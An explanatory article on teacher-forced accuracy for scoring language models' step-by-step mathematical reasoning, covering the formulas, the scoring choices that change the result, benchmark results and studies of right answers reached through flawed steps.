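# Teacher-forced accuracy as a measure of step-by-step reasoning in language models

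## What teacher forcing is and why steps are scored

Teacher-forced accuracy measures how well a language model can follow a worked solution to a problem, usually a mathematical one. A tester gives the model a correct solution up to some point, checks whether the model correctly predicts what comes next, and repeats this at every point until the solution ends. The tester then scores each step by the share of correct predictions within it, without needing a second model to judge the work. If the solution is "5 + 7 = 12, 12 − 6 = 6", for instance, the tester checks whether the model predicts 12 after "5 + 7 =" and 6 after "5 + 7 = 12, 12 − 6 =".

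Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) introduced the name "teacher-forced accuracy" in *Putnam-AXIOM*, a benchmark of 522 problems from the Putnam competition, an annual mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. They wanted a way to examine a model's reasoning as well as its answers that took little compute. Researchers were already using teacher forcing to train neural networks in the 1980s, and the test uses the same procedure.

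### How a language model writes a solution

A language model takes in the text so far, called the prefix, and gives a probability to each possible next token. A token is the unit of text that the model processes: a word, part of a word, a digit or a symbol. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the prefix is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. At this point the model has output only probabilities for the next position, not a sentence.

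To write a sentence, a program repeatedly picks one token from the list, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again on the longer text. In the textbook's example, the program picks "all", and the next list gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The program may draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities (sampling) or always take the most probable one (greedy decoding). Both methods are free-running generation, in which the model continues from its own earlier output. Language models are ordinarily used this way, for example when a chatbot writes a page of algebra.

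Any error therefore becomes part of the input for everything after it. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of ways to grade such solutions, mentions the puzzle Game of 24, in which the solver must make 24 from four numbers. With 4, 5, 6 and 7, one solution is 5 + 7 = 12, 12 − 6 = 6, 6 × 4 = 24. If a model writes "5 + 7 = 13" instead, the 13 becomes part of the prefix, and correct arithmetic from there gives 13 − 6 = 7 and 7 × 4 = 28. Later tokens may correct the error, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that they will.

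### Teacher forcing, from training to testing

Under teacher forcing, a model is given a fixed text and its prediction is recorded at each position. It predicts each token from the true tokens before it, even if its earlier predictions were wrong. Jurafsky and Martin describe a parlour game that works the same way, called the Shannon game after Claude Shannon. One player chooses a passage and the other guesses its words from left to right, hearing the correct word after each miss, so a player who gets the fourth word wrong still has a fair chance at the fifth.

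In symbols, let $q$ be the problem, $s_1, \ldots, s_N$ the tokens of the written solution and $\hat{s}_i$ the model's top prediction at position $i$. Free-running generation with greedy decoding computes

$$\hat{s}_i = \arg\max_v P(v \mid q, \hat{s}_1, \ldots, \hat{s}_{i-1})$$

and teacher forcing computes

$$\hat{s}_i = \arg\max_v P(v \mid q, s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1}).$$

The two equations differ only in the hats on the right-hand side. In the puzzle above, a model that predicts 13 for the first sum is marked wrong on that step under teacher forcing. The prefix then continues with the correct value, 12, and the model can still get the subtraction and the multiplication right. The tester learns that the model failed at one addition, whereas the free-running attempt would have shown only a wrong answer of 28.

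The term "teacher forcing" goes back to Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and feeds its earlier state back into itself, so early mistakes carry forward. Under their definition, as quoted by the tutorial site Machine Learning Mastery, the trainer replaces a unit's actual output with the target value, where one exists, in all later computation. Williams and Zipser did not claim to have invented the technique, which they described as already "frequently used", and later writers also credit work by Jordan from 1986.

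*Learning State Space Trajectories in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pearlmutter, 1988) cites Williams and Zipser's report that teacher forcing radically improved learning time. Pearlmutter's own version, for networks that run in continuous time, held the output units on their target path and defined the error as the amount of control needed to keep them there. This is quite close to the later idea of testing a model by counting how often the teacher has to correct it.

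Most of today's language models are transformers, which can process all positions of a text at once. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) describes teacher forcing as the implicit standard for training them. The model receives the whole true sequence, and a mask stops each position from using any token after it. A single pass over a 500-token solution therefore yields 500 predictions, each based only on the true tokens before it. Generating 500 tokens freely takes 500 passes, one after another, because each predicted token becomes part of the input for the next.

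*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) treats the two procedures as separate modes of next-token prediction, one for inference and one for training. To use the training mode as a test, run the pass without updating the model's weights and compare the predictions with the text. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, already make this comparison in their training loss, which is the share of positions where the model, given a true prefix, predicts the wrong token. Token accuracy is one minus that share. For evaluation, they let the model run freely and check only its last token, which can give a very different result.

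A tester can also record the probability the model gave the true token, as well as whether that token ranked first. This practice is also old. For example, Jurafsky and Martin classify an opinion of a film by comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" after a fixed prefix, without having the model generate any text.

### Steps, answers and verifiers

A step is one segment of a solution that makes a single inference or calculation, such as "12 − 6 = 6". Real solutions are rarely divided this clearly, and Lee and Hockenmaier report that evaluators often split the text at sentence ends or blank lines. The amount of reasoning in each piece then depends on the formatting a model learned in training, so some evaluators use a language model to split the text, or split it by grammatical role. A sentence such as "substituting and simplifying, we get x = 3" can count as one inference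 or four, so the step score depends on how the evaluator splits the text.

The usual alternative to scoring steps is a final-answer check, which compares only a solution's last answer with the known one. In *Putnam-AXIOM*, the model has to put its answer in a marked box. A program converts the boxed expression and the correct one into algebraic objects and tests whether their difference is zero, so 0.5 and 1/2 count as equal. This check is objective and easy to run on thousands of problems, but it can't score problems that ask only for a proof. Gulati and colleagues had to modify 221 of their 522 problems, adding a last computation so that there would be a single value to box. For example, one original problem asked for a description of all whole numbers with a certain property, and the modified version asks for the sum of the first *k* of them.

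The more basic limitation is that the check ignores everything above the last line. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, a set of automatic measures for reasoning steps, write that "we simply do not know" how often the stated steps support the final answer. This may be tolerable for somebody who only wants the answer, but it matters more when the solution is a proof or when the steps are themselves training material. Lee and Hockenmaier list uses of step scores besides grading: choosing among candidate solutions, rewarding a model during training, and steering a search while the solution is incomplete.

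A verifier is a separate model or program that judges whether a solution or a step is correct. The strictest verifiers are programs that check formal proofs, in which every inference follows fixed rules. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) describes a system that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam exam in Lean, a language for writing such proofs. But most solutions that people and models write are ordinary prose mixed with formulas, which a proof checker can't check. For those, the verifier is usually another language model. Evaluators may prompt it to find the first error or to judge one step at a time, or they may use a generative verifier, which writes out its reasons before it gives a score.

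A process reward model is a verifier trained to score each step of a solution. According to Lee and Hockenmaier, it is usually a language model with a small extra component that outputs a number. The number's meaning depends on the training labels. Some developers label each step as correct or incorrect, while others label it by how likely the solution is to reach the right answer from there, estimated from many continuations. The two kinds of label can disagree. In the puzzle of making 24 from 4, 5, 6 and 7, the step "4 + 5 = 9" is correct arithmetic, but no combination of 9, 6 and 7 by the four basic operations gives 24. Gulati and colleagues offer teacher-forced accuracy as a lighter option because it needs no step labels or trained judge. It does need a reference solution, which is a worked solution that the tester takes as correct and compares the predictions with.

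### Two questions that share one procedure

People use teacher forcing to answer two different questions, and much of the confusion about the resulting scores comes from mixing them up.

One question is whether a model can take each step of a correct solution. The tester treats the reference solution as correct and scores the model against it. If the solution has "12 − 6 = 6" and the model predicts 7 as the result, the model is marked wrong. Teacher-forced accuracy, as Gulati and colleagues use the term, addresses this question. The score is conditional, because the model makes every prediction with correct work before it. It also depends on which correct solution the tester chose. The same puzzle has another solution, 7 − 6 = 1, 1 + 5 = 6, 6 × 4 = 24, and a model inclined to start that way loses marks against the first solution despite making no error.

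The other question is whether the steps in a written solution are correct. Here the model is used to test the text. Suppose a student has written "12 − 6 = 7". A competent model gives the 7 very little probability, which points to the mistake. This method is attractive because it needs no reference solution. However, the tester has to trust the model, and even a good model gives low probability to many things that are merely unusual, such as an odd first step or unfamiliar notation.

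So a low score can mean either that the model is weak or that the step is bad, and the teacher-forced pass alone is not enough to tell which. Deciding requires independent evidence that the text is sound or that the model is capable.

To support their measure, Gulati and colleagues compare teacher-forced accuracy with the ROSCOE measures to see which tracks final-answer accuracy more closely across models. ROSCOE grades reasoning that the model wrote, while teacher-forced accuracy grades the model on reasoning that somebody else wrote. Both might be useful stand-ins for final-answer accuracy, but a high teacher-forced score does not show that any particular solution the model writes on its own is correct.

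### An unsettled name

The term "Teacher-Forced Accuracy" is recent and still loosely defined. Gulati and colleagues presented a smaller version of their benchmark, with 236 problems, at a 2024 workshop, and an undated draft of that size, *Putnam AXIOM ICLR Submission*, already uses the term. The 2025 paper describes the measure as how well a model predicts each reference step, but its formula averages over all the tokens of the solution without dividing them into steps. A 100-token solution with 20 misses therefore scores 0.80 whether the misses are scattered or make up one entire step. Scoring by step refines the published formula and fits the published description better.

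The wider field has not adopted a common term either. Lee and Hockenmaier say that the terminology for evaluating steps is highly unstandardized. They sort existing measures into eight kinds, none of which is agreement with a reference solution under teacher forcing.

Similar names can also refer to quite different tests. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), a study of how small models do arithmetic, uses "teacher-forcing fidelity" for the rate at which a model gives the expected continuation after a prefix of its own correct reasoning. The researchers use this rate for screening and drop any combination of model and experiment that falls below 0.80. One model fell below that threshold twice, with scores of about 0.58.

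*Characterize Then Distill* (2026) applies teacher forcing to a small "student" model that learns from a larger "teacher" model. It measures the student's perplexity on a fixed text, the teacher's reasoning on each of 150 test notes. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better. The researchers correctly classify the result as fidelity to the teacher. The teacher's own answers on those notes score only 0.227 on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and spurious answers, so a student could predict the teacher's reasoning perfectly and still be learning its mistakes.

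## How the score is computed

To compute the score, a tester needs a problem, a reference solution and access to the model's predictions at every position. The procedure has five stages:

1. Join the problem and the reference solution into one text and convert it into tokens.
2. Split the solution into steps and note which tokens belong to which step.
3. Run the model once over the whole text under teacher forcing.
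4. At each position in the solution, compare the model's top prediction with the reference token, and mark a hit or a miss.
5. Combine the marks into a score for each step and for the whole solution.

The comparison in stage 4 is easy to misalign by one position. A language model's output at each token is a prediction of the next token, so the prediction for the first token of the solution comes from the last token of the problem. The tester has to shift the predictions by one position before comparing them with the solution. Tokens in the problem don't count towards the score, because the model isn't expected to predict them.

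The model's input doesn't mark the step boundaries, except through any line breaks or numbering in the text. The tester can redo stages 2 and 5 on saved predictions without running the model again, so one run can produce several quite different scores. A published score is hard to interpret unless the tester also publishes the rules used to compute it.

### Token accuracy, step accuracy and step likelihood

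As before, $s_i$ is the reference token at position $i$ and $\hat{s}_i$ the model's top prediction there. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. Token accuracy is the plain average of these marks, and it is the formula that Gulati and colleagues published as teacher-forced accuracy:

$$\text{token accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

For a score by step, suppose the solution has $K$ steps, and let $C_k$ be the set of tokens in step $k$ that the tester has chosen to count. The share of hits within the step is

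$$a_k = \frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{i \in C_k} c_i$$

and step accuracy is the share of steps in which every chosen token is a hit:

$$\text{step accuracy} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[a_k = 1]$$

If a step contains no chosen tokens, the tester leaves it out of $K$. A tester could also average the $a_k$ directly, but this changes little. The result equals the plain average over chosen tokens if every step has the same number of them. Otherwise, tokens in steps with fewer chosen tokens get more weight.

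When every token in a step must be predicted correctly, the step passes exactly when greedy decoding from the correct prefix would reproduce it word for word. If the model's first prediction is right, greedy decoding adds the true token, so the next prefix is also correct, and the same reasoning applies to each later token. If any prediction is wrong, greedy decoding departs from the true step at the first wrong token, and the step fails.

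Step likelihood uses the probability that the model gave to each reference token, and it comes in two forms, the mean and the minimum:

$$L_k^{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{i \in C_k} \log P(s_i \mid q, s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

$$L_k^{\text{min}} = \min_{i \in C_k} \log P(s_i \mid q, s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

Both are zero or negative, and a value closer to zero means that the step was more predictable to the model. Gulati and colleagues also compute the cross-entropy, which is the mean over a whole solution with the sign reversed, and the perplexity, which is the exponential of the cross-entropy. Another version, bits per character, divides the total by the number of characters instead of tokens, which makes models easier to compare because two models may split the same solution into different numbers of tokens. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) had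 already scored single steps by perplexity, alongside three prompted checks for relevance, mathematical accuracy and logical coherence.

### An invented example

The following problem is invented. Three adults and four children visit a museum, where a ticket costs 12 for an adult and 7 for a child. They pay with 80. How much change do they get? The reference solution has four steps:

- Adults: 3 × 12 = 36.
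- Children: 4 × 7 = 28.
- Total: 36 + 28 = 64.
- Change: 80 − 64 = 16.

If each word, number and symbol is one token, each step has eight tokens and the solution has 32. Suppose a model predicts 21 where the reference has 28 and gets everything else right, though a real model would probably miss a label or two as well. Token accuracy is 31/32, or 96.9%. Step accuracy, with all tokens counted, is 3/4, or 75%.

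The mistake has little effect on the average because only four of the 32 tokens are results of a calculation. The others are labels, punctuation, equals signs, operators, and numbers that the model can copy from the problem or an earlier step. A model that got all four calculations wrong and everything else right would still have a token accuracy of 28/32, or 87.5%.

The missed token also matters more than its share of the score suggests. If the model were generating freely, its incorrect 21 would lead to a total of 57 and change of 23.

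The same gap appears in real measurements, at least for short factual answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, gave 2,000 questions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. A second language model judged that about a third of its freely generated answers agreed with the reference. On those questions, it predicted 40.6% of the reference tokens under teacher forcing but matched the whole answer, token for token, only 0.5% of the time. On the questions where its own answer disagreed with the reference, it still predicted 37.6% of the tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute this to fluency. After "Massachusetts", the model will probably predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

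The 0.5% is misleadingly low, because requiring every token to match counts a correct answer in different words as a failure. That rule is too strict for ordinary prose, but averaging over every token is too lenient. The average is still the version people see most often. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models by reinforcement learning, notes that the token accuracy shown during ordinary fine-tuning is this average, and that it tends to look high.

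### Rules that change the result

The single miss in the museum example can produce almost any score, depending on the rule:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| All tokens, averaged | 96.9% |
| Four steps, all tokens must be right | 75% |
| Two steps (tickets, then total and change) | 50% |
| The whole solution as one step | 0% |
| Result tokens only, averaged | 75% |
| First five tokens of each step | 100% |
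| Top two predictions count, and 28 ranked second | 100% |

When a language model splits the reference solution into steps, its prompt has to define a step. *Step-GRPO* (2026), for example, defines it as a coherent unit of thought, calculation or reflection. Its prompt also has the model label each step as forward progress, verification or redundancy. A tester can use these labels to leave remarks like "wait, let me check" out of the score, which is useful when the reference solution is a model's reasoning and contains many of them.

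Longer steps are harder to pass even if the reasoning in them is no harder. If a model predicts each token correctly with probability $p$, and its misses are independent, it passes a step of $n$ tokens with probability $p^n$. At 97% per token, this is about 78% for eight tokens and 30% for 40. Token accuracies are often much lower. The 14 open models that Gulati and colleagues scored on Putnam problems had accuracies from 63.4% to 78.4%. At 75%, a model would pass an eight-token step 10% of the time and a 20-token step about 0.3% of the time. Real misses tend to cluster, so the true figures would be somewhat higher, but step accuracy over all tokens would still be close to zero for most written mathematics. The tester therefore has to choose which tokens count.

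The simplest way to choose which tokens to score is to count only results, such as the number after each equals sign. A short program can find these, and they don't depend on wording. But this rule misses errors in setting up a calculation. If a model would have added 4 and 7 instead of multiplying them, it mispredicts the "×", which doesn't count. It is then given the correct "4 × 7 =" and may well predict 28. Counting operators and the numbers they act on would catch this error. Choosing tokens is harder for proofs, because a sentence such as "since *f* is continuous, it attains a maximum" has no obvious result token.

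A convenient rule can also leave out the tokens that matter. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) measures token accuracy over the first five tokens of each answer, which is reasonable for the short answers and translations in that study. Applied to each step of the museum solution, the same rule would score "Children: 4 × 7" but not the result.

Another option is to count tokens with high entropy, meaning those where a model spreads its probability over many candidates:

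$$H_i = -\sum_v P(v \mid q, s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1}) \log P(v \mid q, s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

The entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and 0.69 (using natural logarithms) if two tokens have half each. This rule removes punctuation and predictable words without anyone having to define a result, but it also removes confident mistakes. If the model in the example gives 21 nearly all the probability, its entropy there is low, so a filter based on that model drops the one position where the model was wrong. Using a different model for the filter reduces this problem, though the two models may share the same confident mistake.

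**Numbers made of several tokens.** Some models process 28 as a single token and others as a 2 followed by an 8. If the number is split, a model that would have answered 21 still gets the first digit right. With every number in the example split into digits, the solution has 41 tokens and the model scores 40/41, or 97.6%, slightly more than before for the same mistake. In *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of how models pick among acceptable numbers, altering a model's internal state changed its reply from 17 to 15. The change appeared only at the second token because both numbers start with 1. Teacher forcing also helps the model with long numbers by revealing each correct digit before it predicts the next. The safest rule is to score each number as one unit and count it as right only if every digit is right.

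**Top-1 or top-*k*.** A tester can count a prediction as correct if the reference token is among the model's *k* most probable tokens. This can give credit when the model ranks a synonym first, such as "so" ahead of "therefore". It is too lenient for calculated numbers, because a model that ranks 21 first and the correct answer, 28, second can get credit even though it would write 21. The study of noisy fine-tuning also uses the reciprocal rank, which scores the reference token 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. A sensible compromise might be to allow several candidates for words and only one for numbers.

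**Mean or minimum.** For step likelihood, suppose the model gives 28 a probability of 0.05 and every other token in the step 0.95. The mean log-probability is −0.42, equivalent to a typical token probability of 0.66. If the same step were padded to 40 tokens, the typical probability would rise to 0.88, and the mistake would be hard to see. The minimum is 0.05 in both cases. But the minimum depends entirely on one token, which in ordinary prose may be an unusual word rather than an error. Taking the minimum over only numbers and operators avoids much of this problem.

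The choice between confidence measures may matter less when a model has little freedom in how it words a solution. In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025), researchers trained models to solve shortest-path problems in a small artificial language and found that the average probability of the tokens a model wrote was equivalent to another confidence measure, "min-margin". That result probably doesn't carry over to solutions written in English.

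### Next-token accuracy on competition mathematics

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong et al., 2025) measured token accuracy only on high-entropy tokens. The text came from 200 test samples of Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 competition problems with solutions. Token positions were sorted by the entropy of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, with those above 0.5 labelled "easy", those above 1.0 "medium" and those above 1.5 "hard". The labels apply to individual tokens, so an easy problem can contain hard tokens. As the paper defines them, the sets overlap, and every hard position also counts as medium and easy. Positions below 0.5, which include most punctuation and routine wording, are excluded, which is one reason the scores are so much lower than the Putnam scores of 0.634 to 0.784.

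Dong and colleagues mainly aimed to train a model to reason before each prediction. In ordinary teacher forcing, the model predicts the next token immediately. Their model first wrote a chain of thought about what might come next, then gave its prediction. During training, it made eight attempts at each position and received a reward of 1 for each attempt that matched the true text. The prefix is still the true text, but this method generates hundreds of tokens per position, while ordinary teacher forcing needs only one pass over the whole solution.

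Predictions vary in length, so the score also needs a matching rule. A prediction counts as right if its characters (strictly, its bytes) exactly match the start of the true continuation and end where one of the true tokens ends. If the text continues with 28 as two tokens, both "28" and "2" are right. This makes different tokenizations comparable, but a model can still get full credit for predicting only the first digit. Dong and colleagues tried rewarding only the first token instead, and performance was about the same.

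In *Reinforcement Mid-Training*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) later used the same kind of test, again with 200 Omni-MATH samples. They added a limit on reasoning length, started training on easier tokens, and mixed in ordinary next-token training. Their models are RMT-R1, built on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and RMT-Q3, built on Qwen3-14B.

| Study | Model and method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
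| Dong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B, immediate | 41.90 | 30.03 | 20.65 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, immediate | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, reasoning first | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| | RPT-14B (trained), reasoning first | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |
| Tian and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, immediate | 42.04 | 31.71 | 19.64 |
| | Qwen3-14B, immediate | 47.89 | 34.61 | 25.01 |
| | Qwen3-14B, reasoning first | 8.47 | 5.08 | 4.51 |
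| | RPT (trained), reasoning first | 48.67 | 35.84 | 23.03 |
| | RMT-R1 (trained), reasoning first | 62.50 | 43.96 | 34.14 |
| | RMT-Q3 (trained), reasoning first | 76.92 | 55.79 | 44.64 |

The two studies agree closely on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the only model that both tested without extra training, which suggests that the measure is reasonably repeatable. The most surprising result is that reasoning first, without special training, cuts accuracy on easy tokens from about 42% to about 3%. This drop probably doesn't mean that thinking makes the model worse at mathematics, because guessing the next fragment of someone else's text is an unfamiliar task for a model trained to solve problems. Accuracy also depends heavily on the prompt, ranging from 3.0% to 6.0% across the seven wordings that Dong and colleagues tried.

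The gains from training are also hard to interpret as gains in reasoning, because many high-entropy tokens are choices of wording. Tian and colleagues give an example from a problem about students leaving a row of seats. The text stops after "is the" in a sentence about *p*, the chance that nobody has to pass anyone else on the way out, and the expected next token is "probability". RMT-Q3 predicts it, while RPT generates 1,376 tokens of reasoning and predicts "same". Neither prediction requires solving the problem. The training and test solutions also come from the same collection, so a model can improve by learning how such solutions are usually phrased.

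Results on problem solving are mixed. Tian and colleagues tested the models on 600 problems from another collection, Skywork, before any further training. RMT-R1 solved 24.08% of them, only slightly more than the 23.00% solved by the model it was built on, despite a gain of about 20 points on easy tokens. RMT-Q3 solved 25.17%, compared with 12.84% for Qwen3-14B. Dong and colleagues, using a different sample of Skywork problems, found that their training raised accuracy from 51.2% to 56.3%. Ordinary next-token training on the same text lowered it to 10.7%, even though that method directly trains a model to predict reference tokens.

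### Letting the model write a whole step

To avoid penalizing wording, the tester can give the model a correct prefix, let it write the next step freely, and compare only the result with the reference. After "Adults: 3 × 12 = 36.", a model might write "The four children pay 4 × 7 = 28." This misses several reference tokens but passes because the result is right. The next test starts again from the reference solution, so a mistake in one step still doesn't affect later ones.

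The tester has to decide where the model's step ends and which number in it is the result. The model may also combine two steps or take a valid step that the reference doesn't contain, such as 80 − 36 = 44. Greedy decoding gives a pass or fail for each step, while repeated sampling gives a success rate. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), a study of training small models on a larger model's explanations, estimates such a rate by sampling several explanations of a step, having the small model write one completion for each, and counting how many completions are correct.

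For algebra, a program can do the matching. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) uses SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, to run two checks on each equation that a model writes while solving a problem. The "anchored" check tests whether the equation follows from the equations the model wrote earlier, and the "cumulative" check tests whether it follows from the original equation and all the operations so far. Suppose that a model starts from 2*x* + 4 = 10, subtracts 4 and wrongly writes 2*x* = 7. If it then divides by 2 and writes *x* = 3.5, it passes the anchored check and fails the cumulative one. If it instead recovers from its mistake and writes *x* = 3, it fails the anchored check and passes the cumulative one. When the prefix comes from a correct reference solution, the two checks agree on the next step, because there is no earlier mistake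 to carry forward.

When steps are written in prose, a language model is usually needed to match them to the reference. *MM-THEBench* (2026) prompts a model to label each comparison as a match, partial match or mismatch, and to treat "twelve" and "12" as equal. *ExpRL* (2026) includes a prompt for judging whether a single step could be a useful next step on a path that matches the reference solution. A step that takes a different approach counts only if it explicitly supports the same intermediate claims. These methods are more flexible than comparing tokens, but they require a judge, which teacher-forced accuracy was supposed to make unnecessary.

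### Letting the model choose between two steps

Another variant needs neither free writing nor a judge. The tester takes a correct prefix, adds either the correct next step or a corrupted copy of it, and checks which one the model finds more probable. Over $M$ such pairs, with $u_m$ the prefix, $r_m$ the correct step and $w_m$ the corrupted one, the score is

$$\text{choice accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\left[P(r_m \mid u_m) > P(w_m \mid u_m)\right]$$

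Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Researchers already test grammar this way. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses several such tests, including BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of slightly different English sentences. Only one sentence in each pair is acceptable.

The two steps should have the same length, because each extra token lowers a step's total probability. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a study of how models respond to errors in their reasoning, uses a suitable method, which is to swap operators, add one to numbers and exchange words such as "plus" and "minus" while keeping the length and structure of the step.

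The score depends heavily on how plausible the corrupted step is. In the museum example, adding one to the result gives "4 × 7 = 29". A model that would have written 21 may still assign a higher probability to 28 than to 29, and so pass. Swapping the operator gives "4 + 7 = 28", which the model can reject as bad arithmetic without using the problem. A better test would be "4 + 7 = 11", because the arithmetic is correct and the model needs the problem to tell that the step is wrong.

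This kind of choice can be a lenient test, because a model can pick the right answer from two candidates without producing it by itself. Liu and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct compare the correct answer with a single wrong one on a second set of factual questions. It preferred the correct answer 97.6% of the time when its own free answer agreed with the reference, and 81.2% of the time when its free answer disagreed.

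In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) use wrong candidates that are harder to reject. Their test of "next-step derivability" uses logic problems that take 10 to 20 steps. At six random points in each proof, they add three steps that follow from the proof so far and three that appear later in the proof but don't follow yet. In the museum example, a wrong candidate of this kind would be "80 − 64 = 16" offered right after the price of the adult tickets. Such a step is well formed and true, so a model can't reject it for bad arithmetic or odd wording.

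Zhou and colleagues use the model's internal state instead of the probabilities of the steps. They record that state after each candidate and train a logistic regression classifier to tell from it whether the step follows, using 450 problems for training and another 100 for testing. After the models were trained on proofs in ordinary language, the score rose from 32.0 to 51.5 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only from 43.3 to 44.3 for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. With equal numbers of valid and invalid steps, guessing on each candidate would give about 50%, so these figures probably reflect a stricter rule, such as getting several candidates right at once. The classifier shows whether the model's internal state contains information about valid steps, but the model may not use that information when it picks its next token.

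## Reasoning errors that a final-answer check misses

Suppose a model solves the museum problem by writing 3 × 12 = 36, 4 × 7 = 21, 36 + 21 = 64 and 80 − 64 = 16. The second and third calculations are wrong, but the correct change is 16, so a final-answer check marks the solution correct. Researchers call a solution a false positive when its answer is right but at least one of its steps is unsound. Estimates of how many right answers are false positives range from about 1% to over 80%, depending on the problems, the model and how strictly the steps are marked.

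### How often right answers rest on wrong steps

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, built MathOlympiadEval, a set of 204 competition problems with solutions from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The developers of both models had trained them by rewarding right final answers. Graduate students in mathematics checked the solutions in three rounds, with a different person each time. A solution passed only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps. Of the 204 problems, 58 ask for a proof and the other 146 have a definite answer:

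| Source of the problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a public training set | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 |

The models got 80.1% of the answers right, but only 49.6% of those right answers had sound reasoning behind them. The zero for the International Olympiad is less surprising given that its problems normally require a proof even when the answer is short, so a correct guess fails. Guo and colleagues write that 57.7% of the OpenMathReasoning solutions are flawed, but in their results table 57.7% is the share of right answers with sound reasoning.

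Sampling more solutions doesn't eliminate faulty reasoning behind correct answers. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 256 solutions per problem from open models and had a reward model pick one. People then checked the chosen solution step by step, ignoring small slips that didn't affect the answer. Accuracy rose with the number of samples, but it was always lower when people checked the reasoning than when the final answer was checked automatically. False positives, meaning correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, were more common on harder problems. They were also more common in general-purpose models than in models trained for mathematics. A mathematical model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than a general one with 70 billion.

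The effect is largest for a popular measure called pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts reaches the right answer. A larger N makes it more likely that one attempt will be right by luck. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by rewarding right answers, and let it make 1,024 attempts at each problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. It solved about 58% of the problems by final answer. When a correct attempt counted only if its reasoning was also sound, the figure fell to 26.7%. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the reasoning, and it agreed well with human experts in a separate comparison (an F1 of 0.90).

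Mang and colleagues also tested larger models on 32 questions that the small model had only ever answered correctly through unsound reasoning. False positives made up 4 of 29 right answers for GPT-5 with thinking, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking, and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. These rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary problems, because these questions lend themselves to shortcuts. The models all date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

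Some published gaps between final-answer accuracy and a stricter reasoning score don't show how often models make reasoning errors. In *DAG-MATH* (Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026), models state which earlier steps each step depends on, and a solution counts as "perfect reasoning" if the answer is right and every step before the last one feeds into a later step. On the 2025 AIME, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 52.4% of answers right but managed perfect reasoning only 17.0% of the time. With thinking switched on, the figures were 64.0% and 35.9%. The 35-point gap without thinking is the share of solutions that had the right answer but at least one unused step. It isn't an error rate, because an unused step can be true, and a false step can pass if a later step cites it.

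### The kinds of error

Four annotators working with Mang and colleagues examined false positives from the small model and counted 131 issues of six kinds. Some kinds are much more serious than others.

Some reasoning errors are guesses, where the model tests a few cases and declares a general rule (21 issues) or assumes something convenient without proof (18). Wang and colleagues give an example in which the quadratic $f(x) = ax^2 + bx + c$ has to stay between −1 and 1 for all $x$ from 0 to 1, and the question asks for the largest possible value of $|a| + |b| + |c|$. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct assumed that $f(0) = 1$, $f(1/2) = -1$ and $f(1) = 1$, which gives $8x^2 - 8x + 1$ and a total of 17. That answer is correct, but the model only checked that this quadratic stays within the limits and never showed that no other quadratic gives a larger total.

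Others are mistakes that don't change the final answer (15 issues). A model may find $x = -5$ instead of 5 when the question asks only for $|x|$. Mang and colleagues include errors that cancel out in the same category. In the museum problem, a model could write 3 × 12 = 38 and 4 × 7 = 26 and still get the correct total of 64.

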